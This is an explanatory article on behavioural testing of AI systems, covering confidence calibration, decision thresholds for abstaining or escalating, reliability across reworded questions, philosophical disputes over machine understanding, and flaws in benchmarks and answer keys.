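# Behavioural tests of AI systems: confidence calibration, decision thresholds and reliability across contexts

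## What the tests measure

Behavioural tests of confidence and decision-making study an AI system from the outside. A tester gives the system questions and records its answers, how confident it is, and whether it goes ahead or holds back. The tester then compares this record with the correct answers. Most of the systems tested are language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Others are agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them take actions such as issuing a refund or editing a file.

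A phone company might use such a system to answer customers' questions about bills and contracts. The system must pass doubtful questions to a member of staff. Suppose a customer who is moving abroad asks whether she can leave her contract early without paying a fee. Handing the question over takes a few minutes of an employee's time, but a wrong answer may lose the customer money, which the company may have to pay back.

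The tests measure three things. The first is whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy. If it puts its chance of being right at 90% on each of 200 answers, about 180 of them should be right. The second is whether it passes on more questions when errors have worse consequences. If a regulator starts to fine phone companies for wrong advice about fees, a phone company's system should pass on some questions that it used to answer, even though it has the same information as before. The third is whether the first two still hold when questions are reworded or are of a new kind. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions one customer who writes "end my plan" and another who writes "cancel my subscription". An agent has to cope with both to be of much use to real customers.

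A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on the others. It may report its confidence accurately and still answer every question, however serious an error would be. Or it may hand over more questions when instructed to be careful, but pick the wrong ones.

### Confidence and where to find it

Confidence is a system's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. The system may state this estimate, or a tester may infer it.

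Tests can measure a system's confidence in an answer in two ways. The simpler way is to ask the system how confident it is. Its reply, in words ("fairly sure") or as a number, is called verbal confidence. The other way uses token probabilities. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and at every step it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question with options numbered 1 to 4, the probability of the number chosen can serve as the model's confidence in its answer.

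In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured confidence in two ways in four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They read the token probabilities immediately after the word "Answer:". In a separate pass, they showed the model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence by picking one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This verbal confidence was worse than the token probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after accounting for the token probabilities. A result about "the model's confidence" therefore means little unless the tester specifies which measure was used.

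### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches its rate of correct answers. If a system is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the specific confidence values. A system can easily do well on one and poorly on the other, though people often conflate them as "knowing what you don't know".

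*Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives an example of confidence reports that discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers but are poorly calibrated. A system reports 100% confidence whenever it is right and 99% whenever it is wrong. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Anyone who has noticed the pattern can sort the answers without error by accepting those at 100% and checking those at 99%. But a customer who takes the 99% literally will expect almost all of the other 40 answers to be right, when all 40 are wrong.

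A system that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which questions a person should see.

For the phone company, the two faults have different consequences. If it tells the 100/99 system to hand over everything below 90%, the system hands over nothing, because its confidence is always 99% or 100%. Once the company has some questions with known answers, it can fix this by moving the cut-off to 99.5% or by converting the system's numbers into accurate probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues made the second kind of fix to GPT-4o's token probabilities, working out one correction on 1,000 questions and applying it to another 1,000. A correction like theirs doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so it can't help a system that gives every answer the same confidence.

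### From confidence to action

Abstention means declining to answer or act, which includes saying "I don't know" and asking for help. For example, a phone company's system abstains whenever it hands a customer over to a person. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers when it is allowed to abstain. A system can usually raise its accuracy by answering only the questions it is most confident about, but this lowers its coverage.

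GPT-4o's results illustrate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy. When Kumaran and colleagues made it answer all 1,000 factual questions, it got 63.7% right. They then gave it the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining, and a warning that it is "better to be safe than sorry". The model abstained on 56.6%, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Coverage fell from 100% to 43.4%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose to 69.1%. That gain of about five points is worth abstaining on more than half the questions only if errors do serious harm.

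The decision threshold is the confidence above which answering or acting is worth the risk of error. It depends on the costs, not on the system's ability. If a wrong answer costs four times as much as a handover, the threshold is 75%. The decision policy is the rule a system uses to turn confidence into answering, abstaining or something else, and it may not follow the threshold. Threshold-based modulation means that behaviour changes in the right direction and by the right amount when the threshold changes, as the phone company hoped it would when the fines came in.

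These definitions assume that a system first forms an answer and a confidence in it, then compares that confidence with a threshold to decide whether to answer or abstain. Most methods for making language models abstain take this form, according to the survey in *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026). As confidence rises, a system may shift gradually from abstaining to answering. Kumaran and colleagues found this in GPT-4o when its instructions gave no threshold, and estimated that it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

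*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) distinguishes doubt about whether an answer is right from doubt about whether anyone should answer the question as it stands. A single confidence score mixes the two. The customer who asks "can I leave early?" without saying which contract she has raises the second kind. With a separate threshold for each kind of doubt, a model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) kept 75% of its correct answers while staying within set limits on both kinds of error. With one threshold on answer confidence, it kept 31%. This gap is a reason to be suspicious of tests that mix unanswerable questions with merely hard ones and report one figure.

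### Why the two stages are hard to tell apart

Suppose the phone company's system wrongly tells the customer that she can leave for free. It may have given the answer a confidence of 90% when 60% would have been right, or it may have correctly given it 60% and answered because its threshold was 50%. In both cases, the company sees a wrong answer and no handover.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that a constant bias in confidence has the same effect as moving the decision threshold by the same amount in the opposite direction. For example, if the right threshold is 75% and a system applies it but is always overconfident by ten percentage points, it will give 80% confidence to an answer with a true 70% chance of being right, and act on it. It will hand over a case only when the true chance falls below 65%, just as a system with accurate confidence and a 65% threshold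 would.

Errors in a system's confidence and in its decision threshold can therefore cancel. A system that is overconfident by ten points and has a threshold ten points too high makes every decision correctly, so a test of its decisions alone will reveal neither error. The errors stop cancelling when the confidence bias changes, and it does change from task to task. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated that GPT-5-mini put its own accuracy at 80% on average, against a true 78%. But the gaps ranged from 38 points of underconfidence in one set of loan applications to 27 points of overconfidence in one set of Wikipedia comments that it had to judge toxic or not.

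Context covers everything that can vary around a question, such as the wording, the subject, the order of the options, the instructions, the tools available, and random variation between runs. Cross-context reliability means keeping the same accuracy, calibration and decision policy as these vary. Rewording a question doesn't change the correct answer, so it shouldn't change the system's behaviour. A change of subject is less clear-cut because the new questions may be harder. If accuracy falls for that reason, confidence should fall with it, and the system should hand over more questions.

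Walsh (2026), in *Audited calibration under regime shift as a computational test of support-structured broadcast*, simulated what happens when confidence does not adjust when a source becomes less reliable. The simulation used a small program, not a language model. The program combines readings from two sources to decide between two possibilities, and requests one more pair of readings when its confidence is below 80%. In 30% of trials, one source becomes much noisier. Walsh compared versions of the program that had the same first answers and the same threshold, and differed only in how they computed confidence. In the noisy trials, their first answers were right 68.1% of the time. The version that still treated the noisy source as reliable requested more readings in 22.6% of those trials, a lower rate than across all trials, because noise produces extreme readings and the program treated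 these as strong evidence. A version whose confidence accounted for the noise requested more in 81.8% of the noisy trials, but Walsh supplied that version with information about which trials were noisy, which deployed systems seldom have. An observer who saw only the requests might well have called the first version reckless and the second cautious, though their thresholds were the same.

To find out which stage is at fault, a tester has to control one of them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju controlled confidence by telling the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was on cases like the current one. They varied this figure and recorded how often the model handed cases over at each level. Then they withheld the figure and inferred the model's own confidence from how often it handed cases over. This works if the model adopts the supplied figure as its confidence and applies the same threshold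 with and without it, which seems plausible but is hard to check.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked models for their confidence and compared each decision with the one that confidence implied. If a model reports 60% confidence, faces a threshold of 90% and answers anyway, the fault appears to lie in the second stage, where the model uses its confidence to decide. Wang and colleagues concede that a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever estimate its decision depends on. The finding that verbal confidence and token probabilities each predict abstention separately gives this concern some support.

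### Where the tests come from

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, one dry day doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but it should rain on about seventy of every hundred such days. In 1950 Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score for probability forecasts. Rabanser and colleagues include it among their twelve measures of how reliable AI agents are.

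The decision threshold comes from engineering. Machines that read printed characters sometimes misread smudged ones, and setting a doubtful character aside often does less harm than misreading it. Engineers call this the reject option. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described the optimal rule for rejecting and worked out how the error and rejection rates depend on each other. The rule rejects an item when the probability of its most likely reading is too low, and no other rule rejects fewer items for a given error rate. The proof assumes that the true probabilities are known. A language model has only its own estimates of them, which is why calibration matters.

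Chow's idea is still in everyday use. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), an AI judge called JEV gives a verdict on each item, and the verdict stands if JEV's confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise, a stronger AI judge decides without seeing JEV's output. The phone company's system works the same way, except that it hands over to a member of staff. Handing over doesn't help when both judges make the same error, which might also happen with a human as the second judge.

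Psychologists arrived at much the same design because animals cannot be asked how sure they are. In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) showed monkeys a picture and tested them on it after a delay. On some trials a monkey could skip the test and take a less preferred food. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* reports that the monkeys skipped more tests after long delays, and *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports that they were right more often on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. A monkey that skipped at random would do equally well on both. Kumaran and colleagues cite animal experiments of this type as their model, and they repeat the comparison with GPT-4o, reporting 63.7% when it had to answer and 69.1% when it could abstain.

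Later experiments tried to rule out simpler explanations, such as that monkeys just learn to avoid long delays. Monkeys also tend to decline the test when the experimenter has shown them nothing to remember, according to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed monkeys five pictures in a row and asked which of two had come first. The monkeys made more errors and declined more tests when the two had appeared close together. Psychologists use the word metacognition for this ability to monitor one's own performance and act on the result. Hampton thought it probably impossible to show that a monkey consciously experiences remembering, and claimed only that its behaviour serves the same function as conscious memory does in people.

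### What "behavioural" means

The tests for AI systems use only behaviour as evidence: the answers a system gives, the confidence it reports and the cases it hands over. Whether this behaviour amounts to understanding is a separate and disputed question.

One of Kumaran and colleagues' own experiments falls outside the definition. While Google's Gemma 3 27B processed a question, they shifted the numbers passing between its layers towards the pattern typical of high or low confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest shift towards high confidence. An intervention like this can show that confidence affects whether the model abstains, whereas a record of answers shows only that the two are correlated. It also requires access to the model's internals, so the experimenters could not do it with GPT-4o.

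Token probabilities are a borderline case because they are intermediate results of the computation, but some companies return them with the text, so a tester can record them like any other output. If a company returns only the text, the tester has to rely on the system's verbal confidence and its choices.

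## Why tests of genuine understanding are disputed

Before writing any questions, a tester has to decide what a pass would show. Suppose the phone company's system gets 190 of 200 questions about contracts right. The company could conclude that the system will answer about 95% of such questions correctly. It could also conclude that the system understands the contracts. The second conclusion is stronger, because someone who understands a contract can deal with questions that nobody thought to put in the test. It is also much harder to support. Some philosophers think no behaviour could support it, and some computer scientists think the usual exams for language models don't.

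### Three arguments that behaviour is not enough

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with an English rulebook. He can't read Chinese. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing, and the rulebook tells him which Chinese symbols to pass back, based only on their shapes. If the rules are good enough, his replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. A computer that answers questions in Chinese does only what he does in the room, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He thinks that in people and animals, the mind's ability to be about things comes from causal features of the brain. His argument assumes that the replies are as good as a native speaker's, so asking harder questions would not affect it.

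The best-known answer is the systems reply. It grants that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but holds that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes does. Searle responds that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply can say that the man now hosts a second system, which understands Chinese although he doesn't. Neither side can check. The argument depends on intuitions about a man who has memorised an enormous program, which nobody has ever done.

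In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a machine whose programmers have written down every sensible conversation that fits into, say, an hour. When a judge types an opening remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. It converses as sensibly as its programmers would, but only by looking up lines they wrote. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

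Nobody could build Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table of whole conversations. If a judge can make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, ten turns can go in 10^30 different ways, and 27 turns can go in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). Block replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity for sensible conversation, and that a definition fails if it misclassifies any possible machine, even one nobody could build. He seems to be right about the definition. But a tester wants to know what a particular system is probably doing, and the size of the table matters for that. A system that copes with a long, unplanned conversation can't be looking up whole conversations. A table of answers to a published test of 200 questions, however, is tiny. A language model whose training text included those questions and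 answers could pass much as Block's machine would, so testers can use the objection about size to rule out lookup only if they write new questions.

The third argument concerns systems that learn from text. *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes two English speakers who live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It can keep up small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller argue that meaning connects words with something outside language, and that a system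 trained only on sequences of words can't learn that connection.

Unlike Searle and Block, Bender and Koller expect a system without understanding to fail behavioural tests. They tried the bear message on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and its replies were useless. Current chatbots answer it sensibly, so the example is no longer evidence of such a failure. Their argument about meaning may still hold, since an octopus that had read thousands of accounts of people meeting bears could pass on good advice without knowing what a bear is. Critics disagree, arguing that the easiest way to predict so much text about bears may be to build a model of bears. The argument also assumes that a system learns only from text, but many language models now learn from images as well. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, recommends that undergraduates study Bender and Koller's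 paper together with the natural counter-arguments.

### Judging by behaviour anyway

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought it absurd to settle the original question by studying how people use the word "think", because that would amount to an opinion poll. One critic had objected that a machine might write a sonnet without feeling anything. Turing replied that nobody can check whether other people feel anything either. People assume that others think from how they behave, and he saw no reason to hold machines to a stricter standard.

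Turing also pointed out that examiners already use follow-up questions to find out whether a candidate understands a poem or has only memorised it. In his example, the candidate has compared someone to a summer's day, and the examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well. The candidate replies that it wouldn't scan, and that a winter's day would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. Someone who had only memorised the poem would struggle to give these answers.

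Searle rejected the comparison with other people because he saw how we know that they understand as a separate question from what it means to say that they do. The same answers are also weaker evidence of understanding when they come from a language model than when they come from a person. Someone judging another person knows that they both have similar brains and learned language in similar ways, but has no such knowledge about a language model.

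On another view, understanding consists entirely of what a person can do. For example, understanding a contract means being able to explain it, apply it to a new customer, say which change of facts would change the answer, and notice when it doesn't cover the case. *Understanding* (2026), a paper on how to assess automated systems, comes close to this view. It draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who holds that knowing how to exploit something is an important part of grasping it. But the paper also refers to an inner state or feeling, so it doesn't reduce understanding to ability.

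*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives a deliberately minimal account of understanding that an AI system could satisfy. In this account, understanding comes in degrees. Kepler had some understanding of the planets' elliptical orbits, and Newton had more because he derived them from an inverse-square law of force. The account also requires more than the capacity to predict, so correct answers alone wouldn't establish understanding.

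If understanding is a set of abilities, tests can measure it in principle. The dispute is then a practical one over which abilities to test and whether results from a small sample generalise to the rest.

### Why exams work for people

An exam covers a tiny fraction of what a student should know, but a good mark is still usually evidence of understanding. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that this is because people misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways, and examiners write questions that catch them. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

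The formal version starts with the set X of all strings relevant to a concept, for example every poem that someone might call a haiku. An interpretation is a function f that gives each string a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings that rules out every human misunderstanding, meaning that if f belongs to F_h and agrees with f\* on every string in S, then f = f\*.

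A test designed to catch human misunderstandings can miss a language model's. Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways. Some think the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven, and others think any three-line poem is a haiku. An examiner then needs to ask only whether a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables is a haiku. Both groups will say yes, and only people who know the right rule will say no. Now suppose a language model rejects any poem whose middle line has an even number of syllables. It would pass this test, but it would also accept a poem with lines of five, nine and five syllables. No examiner would think to ask about that poem, because no person makes that mistake.

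Mancoridis and colleagues write F_l for the set of interpretations that language models can have. If every interpretation in F_l is also in F_h, a keystone set works for models as it does for people. If F_l contains other misunderstandings, a model can agree with f\* on all of S and differ from it elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Russian legend, and call each string the model gets wrong a potemkin. The argument is sound, but it follows almost directly from the definitions. Experiments are needed to show whether language models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't.

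### Defining a concept and using it

For their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models, released in 2024 or early 2025, defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to apply the concepts by judging whether examples fitted them, generating examples that met set conditions, and editing examples to make them fit or stop fitting.

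In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then supplied "soft" to rhyme with "out" when asked to complete such a poem, but answered that the two words don't rhyme when asked about them separately.

The table shows how often each model made mistakes on concepts it had defined correctly. Its classification rates are half the published ones, which Mancoridis and colleagues doubled so that a model guessing at random would score 1.

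| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The averages hide large differences between subjects. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory generation task, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes generating or editing examples of psychological biases. The generation figures are also based on only one answer per model and concept.

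In a second experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether what it had produced was an example. GPT-4o's answer contradicted its earlier output about 32% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem in writing before answering. In a third experiment, models answered questions from a standard multiple-choice benchmark. When a model got one right, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its answers. On average, the grade differed from the expected one in 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues count this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, since either the answer or the grade must be wrong. However, a right answer to one multiple-choice question is poor evidence of understanding even in a person, who might have guessed.

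*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students memorise definitions for exams without being able to apply them. If so, a definition isn't a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues had anticipated this objection and repeated the analysis with larger keystone sets, counting a model as understanding a concept if it classified ten further examples correctly. The conference version of their paper reports that the share meeting this standard rose from 0.19 when the keystone was a definition alone to 0.40 when it also included four correct classifications. They call the improvement modest, but ten out of ten is a severe standard. Someone who gets each example right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will get all ten right only 35% of the time.

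The post also objects that the paper has no human baseline. This is the paper's most serious gap, because it argues that models differ from people but doesn't measure how people do on the same tasks. It offers only selected examples of mistakes that people who understand the concept supposedly wouldn't make. The post's author guesses that people would do better than the models, which seems likely for rhymes but less likely for payoff matrices. A third objection, that doubling the rates inflates them, is fair for classification. But the post also halves the generation and editing rates, which the paper didn't double, so it reports 20% for each when the real figure is 40%.

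Later work has found similar gaps, though with different tests. In *CORE* (2025), GPT-4o failed multiple-choice mathematics exercises because of conceptual errors, but could then usually describe the concept correctly. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a judge scored 15 models on 400 scenarios about people's rights and the circumstances they live in. All 15 scored higher for comprehending the situation than for working out what it allowed the person to do. The difference averaged 24% but was only 5% for GPT-6.1-sol, the best model on both scores. The two scores come from different scales, so a 4 on one may be harder to reach than a 4 on the other. Still, the error rates of 2024 models may not apply to current ones.

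### When the test hides an ability

A test can also make a system look worse than it is. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does with it on a particular occasion. In a 2020 paper described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Chaz Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction. A child who realises that other people can hold false beliefs might still fail a test of this because she doesn't follow the wording of the question. Similarly, a language model that hasn't been trained to answer questions may be unable to reply in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to possible endings of a sentence show that it can tell the right one from the wrong one. Experimenters also tend to give instructions and practice trials to people but not to models.

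Some of the potemkin tasks had demands of this kind. One prompt asked for an example involving friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity". Game theory prompts could require every number in a payoff matrix to be different. A good example of the concept that misses one of these conditions might count as wrong, though the mistake has little to do with the concept.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of error. The study used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% right when given the grids as tables of numbers and a medium allowance for reasoning, but 5.6% when given the grids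 as pictures. People, who also saw pictures, got 73%.

These scores, on which o3 matches people when the puzzles are given as numbers but does very badly when they are given as pictures, don't show whether a model found the intended rule. Beger and colleagues also asked three models, including o3, to state the rule they had found, and sorted the rules by hand. With numbers, the models often gave rules that fitted the examples but were unrelated to the intended idea. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. With pictures, a substantial share of the models' rules captured the right idea even though the finished grids were wrong. The models had trouble working out the size of the grid, for instance. Letting o3 write and run Python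 code raised its score on pictures to 29.2%.

The rule a model states may not be the one it used to solve the puzzle. Beger and colleagues found that the model's grid followed from its stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they checked, which is fairly reassuring. Their comparison with people is weaker, because people gave rules only for puzzles they solved.

Testers can't always tell which kind of error a model has made. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test in which models judged definitions that had been altered to make them false. One alteration removed the words "in a primary element" from a definition in which a standby component takes over after a failure. Models with the most background knowledge tended to fill in the missing words and accept the definition. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted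 a false definition that at least one other model rejected. This might show a poor grasp of the term, but a human expert reading quickly could make the same mistake because she knows what the definition should contain.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. A tape measure has high construct validity for height and none for intelligence. The construct validity of a benchmark for "reasoning" or "understanding" is less obvious, and a high score doesn't establish it.

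Mancoridis and colleagues survey earlier criticism of AI benchmarks and describe several recurring faults. Benchmark makers put too little effort into collecting data. Models find shortcuts, which are patterns that give the right answer for the wrong reason. Many benchmarks have too few questions to tell two models apart, and a single average can hide a serious weakness. The phone company's test could easily have all of these faults. If staff copied its questions from a help page in the training data, the test would partly measure memory of that page. If 180 of the 200 questions were about bills, the system could get half of the questions on leaving a contract early wrong and still score 95%.

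*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) looks for subjects that benchmarks leave out. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of patterns, each with a short description. A pattern that no benchmark question activates suggests a subject the benchmarks don't test. For Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, the patterns missing from a set of ten benchmarks included one for "questions and references to uncertainty or confusion". The descriptions are approximate and come from one small model, but a gap in this area would matter for testing how a system handles doubt.

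A test can also have more construct validity for a modest claim than for an ambitious one. Hampton's claim about his monkeys was modest because it did not extend to conscious experience.

### Evidence from inside the system

If Block is right that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, the obvious step is to look inside the system. Ever better answers don't seem to be ending the dispute. In July 2026, two months after an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics, Quanta Magazine was still asking what these systems do when they "reason" (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026).

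*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) traces the gap between defining and applying to the internal workings of language models. It argues that they explain a procedure along one pathway and carry it out along another, so a model can explain perfectly how to compare two decimals and then get the comparison wrong. The paper attributes this to the architecture that current language models share. If the architecture fully explained the gap, the gap should persist as models improve. GPT-6.1-sol's small gap on *HEARSAYBENCH* is some evidence that it does not, although the two papers measured different things.

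Behavioural testers have several answers to Block. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine shows that it lacks intelligence, and that Block therefore hasn't shown any need to examine its workings. A more practical answer is that testers often have no access to a model's internals, as with GPT-4o.

Perhaps the strongest answer is that researchers need behaviour to interpret what they find inside a model. Kumaran and colleagues could check that a pattern inside Gemma 3 represented low confidence because shifting the model towards that pattern made it abstain more.

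Internal evidence can still be very useful for predicting what a system will do in untested situations. If a model sorts shapes by colour number, it will probably fail when the numbers are assigned to different colours. A tester who learns about this rule, from either the model's internals or its own explanation, can renumber the colours and check whether the model fails. The disagreement about evidence is then smaller than it looks, because the internal finding has led to a new behavioural test.

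### A claim that a test can support

The phone company can use its result without settling any of this. If it drew its 200 questions at random from those that customers ask, then 190 right answers support the claim that the system would get between about 91% and 97% of such questions right. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that even a model with potemkin understanding, if it scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions, should score about 95% on another sample from the same exam. Searle and Block could accept this kind of inference too, because it makes no assumption about what goes on inside the system.

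The claim has to name the system, the setting and the kind of questions. The company can extend it with further tests, for example by rewording the questions or by letting the system choose between answering and handing over. It can't conclude from "answers 95% of these questions correctly" that the system "understands contracts", and from there that it will handle kinds of questions the company never tested. Mancoridis and colleagues warn against this step, since a model that defines a concept correctly may still be unable to use it. If the company starts selling a new kind of contract, it will need to test the system with new questions about that contract, however well it did on the old ones.

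## Choosing questions and collecting a confidence for each answer

The phone company wants to claim that staff can use its system's confidence to decide which answers to check. To test this, it needs questions with known answers and a confidence for each of the system's answers. The choice of questions can greatly change the result. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, measured GPT-4o's calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.45 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and 0.07 on TriviaQA, a set of easier trivia questions. When Chhikara showed the model four possible answers to each SimpleQA question, the error fell to 0.04.

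The model got 35% of the SimpleQA questions right without the options, 73% with them, and 90% of the trivia questions. Because it was nearly always confident, it looked better calibrated on the questions it got right more often, even though it had not become any better at judging its own answers.

### Choosing the questions

A test needs both right and wrong answers, because discrimination is a comparison between the two. If the company's system gets 190 of 200 questions right, the company has only ten cases from which to learn about confidence in wrong answers. It can collect more wrong answers by adding extra questions of the kinds the system tends to get wrong, but it then has to correct for this when it reports accuracy. Suppose questions about leaving a contract early make up 10% of what customers ask and half of the test. If the system gets 70% of these right and 98% of the others,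 its raw score is 84%, but its accuracy on customers' questions is about 95%.

The company should also expect few answers at some levels of confidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tests models on *KalshiBench*, a set of questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Claude Opus 4.5 gave only 20 predictions a confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in those 20 averaged 94.6%, and 14 were right. This is decent evidence of overconfidence but a poor measure of its size, since the true share of such predictions that are right could be from about 46% to 88%.

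Researchers can keep answers out of a model's training data by asking about events after its training, or by writing new questions and keeping them private. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, with 200 multiple-choice questions in four groups: spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not have learned, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On the last group, the better models usually gave a confidence of 25%, which is right for a guess among four options, but they answered correctly far more often than that. The answers may have been easier to guess than intended, although the one human volunteer got only 28% of them right.

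The answers also have to be checkable, and the rule for checking them affects the measured accuracy. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, graded one set of answers under two rules. Accuracy was about 11 percentage points lower when an answer had to match the key exactly than when it was enough for either one to contain the other. A language model can judge whether two wordings mean the same, but Chhikara found that small models often misjudged this, so a person should check a sample of the grades. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, had people check 200 automatic grades and found five errors. In all five, the program had marked a correct mathematical answer wrong because of its formatting.

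Finally, the company needs separate questions for any recalibration. If answers marked "fairly sure" are right 72% of the time, it can read "fairly sure" as 72% from then on. But it can't use the same answers to show that the correction works, because the 72% was calculated from them. Ghosh and colleagues divided each group of 500 questions into 300 for fitting their statistical models, 100 for calibration and 100 for the final test.

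### Errors in the answer key

Errors in the answer key make a well-calibrated system look overconfident. Suppose the company's system gives 90% confidence to each of 200 answers and gets 180 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the key is wrong on 20 questions, spread evenly, the company will mark about 18 of the right answers wrong. The system's wrong answers will seldom match the key's errors, so the measured accuracy will be about 81%, and the system will appear overconfident by nine percentage points.

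Something similar happened with τ-bench, a test in which agents deal with simulated customers of an airline or a shop. An agent passes a task if its changes leave the database in the state the answer key specifies. Cuadron and colleagues reported in 2025 that 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors, including wrong keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on the full set with their results on the 26 sound tasks. On the sound tasks, the agents were more accurate and scored better on measures of confidence, with calibration improving most. Consistency between runs did not reliably improve.

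Rabanser and colleagues say calibration improved because tasks with wrong answer keys were removed. An agent that confidently solved one of these tasks was marked wrong, so it looked overconfident. This probably explains most of the improvement, but not all of it. Some of the removed tasks were ambiguous, and an agent that was very confident about an ambiguous task really was overconfident.

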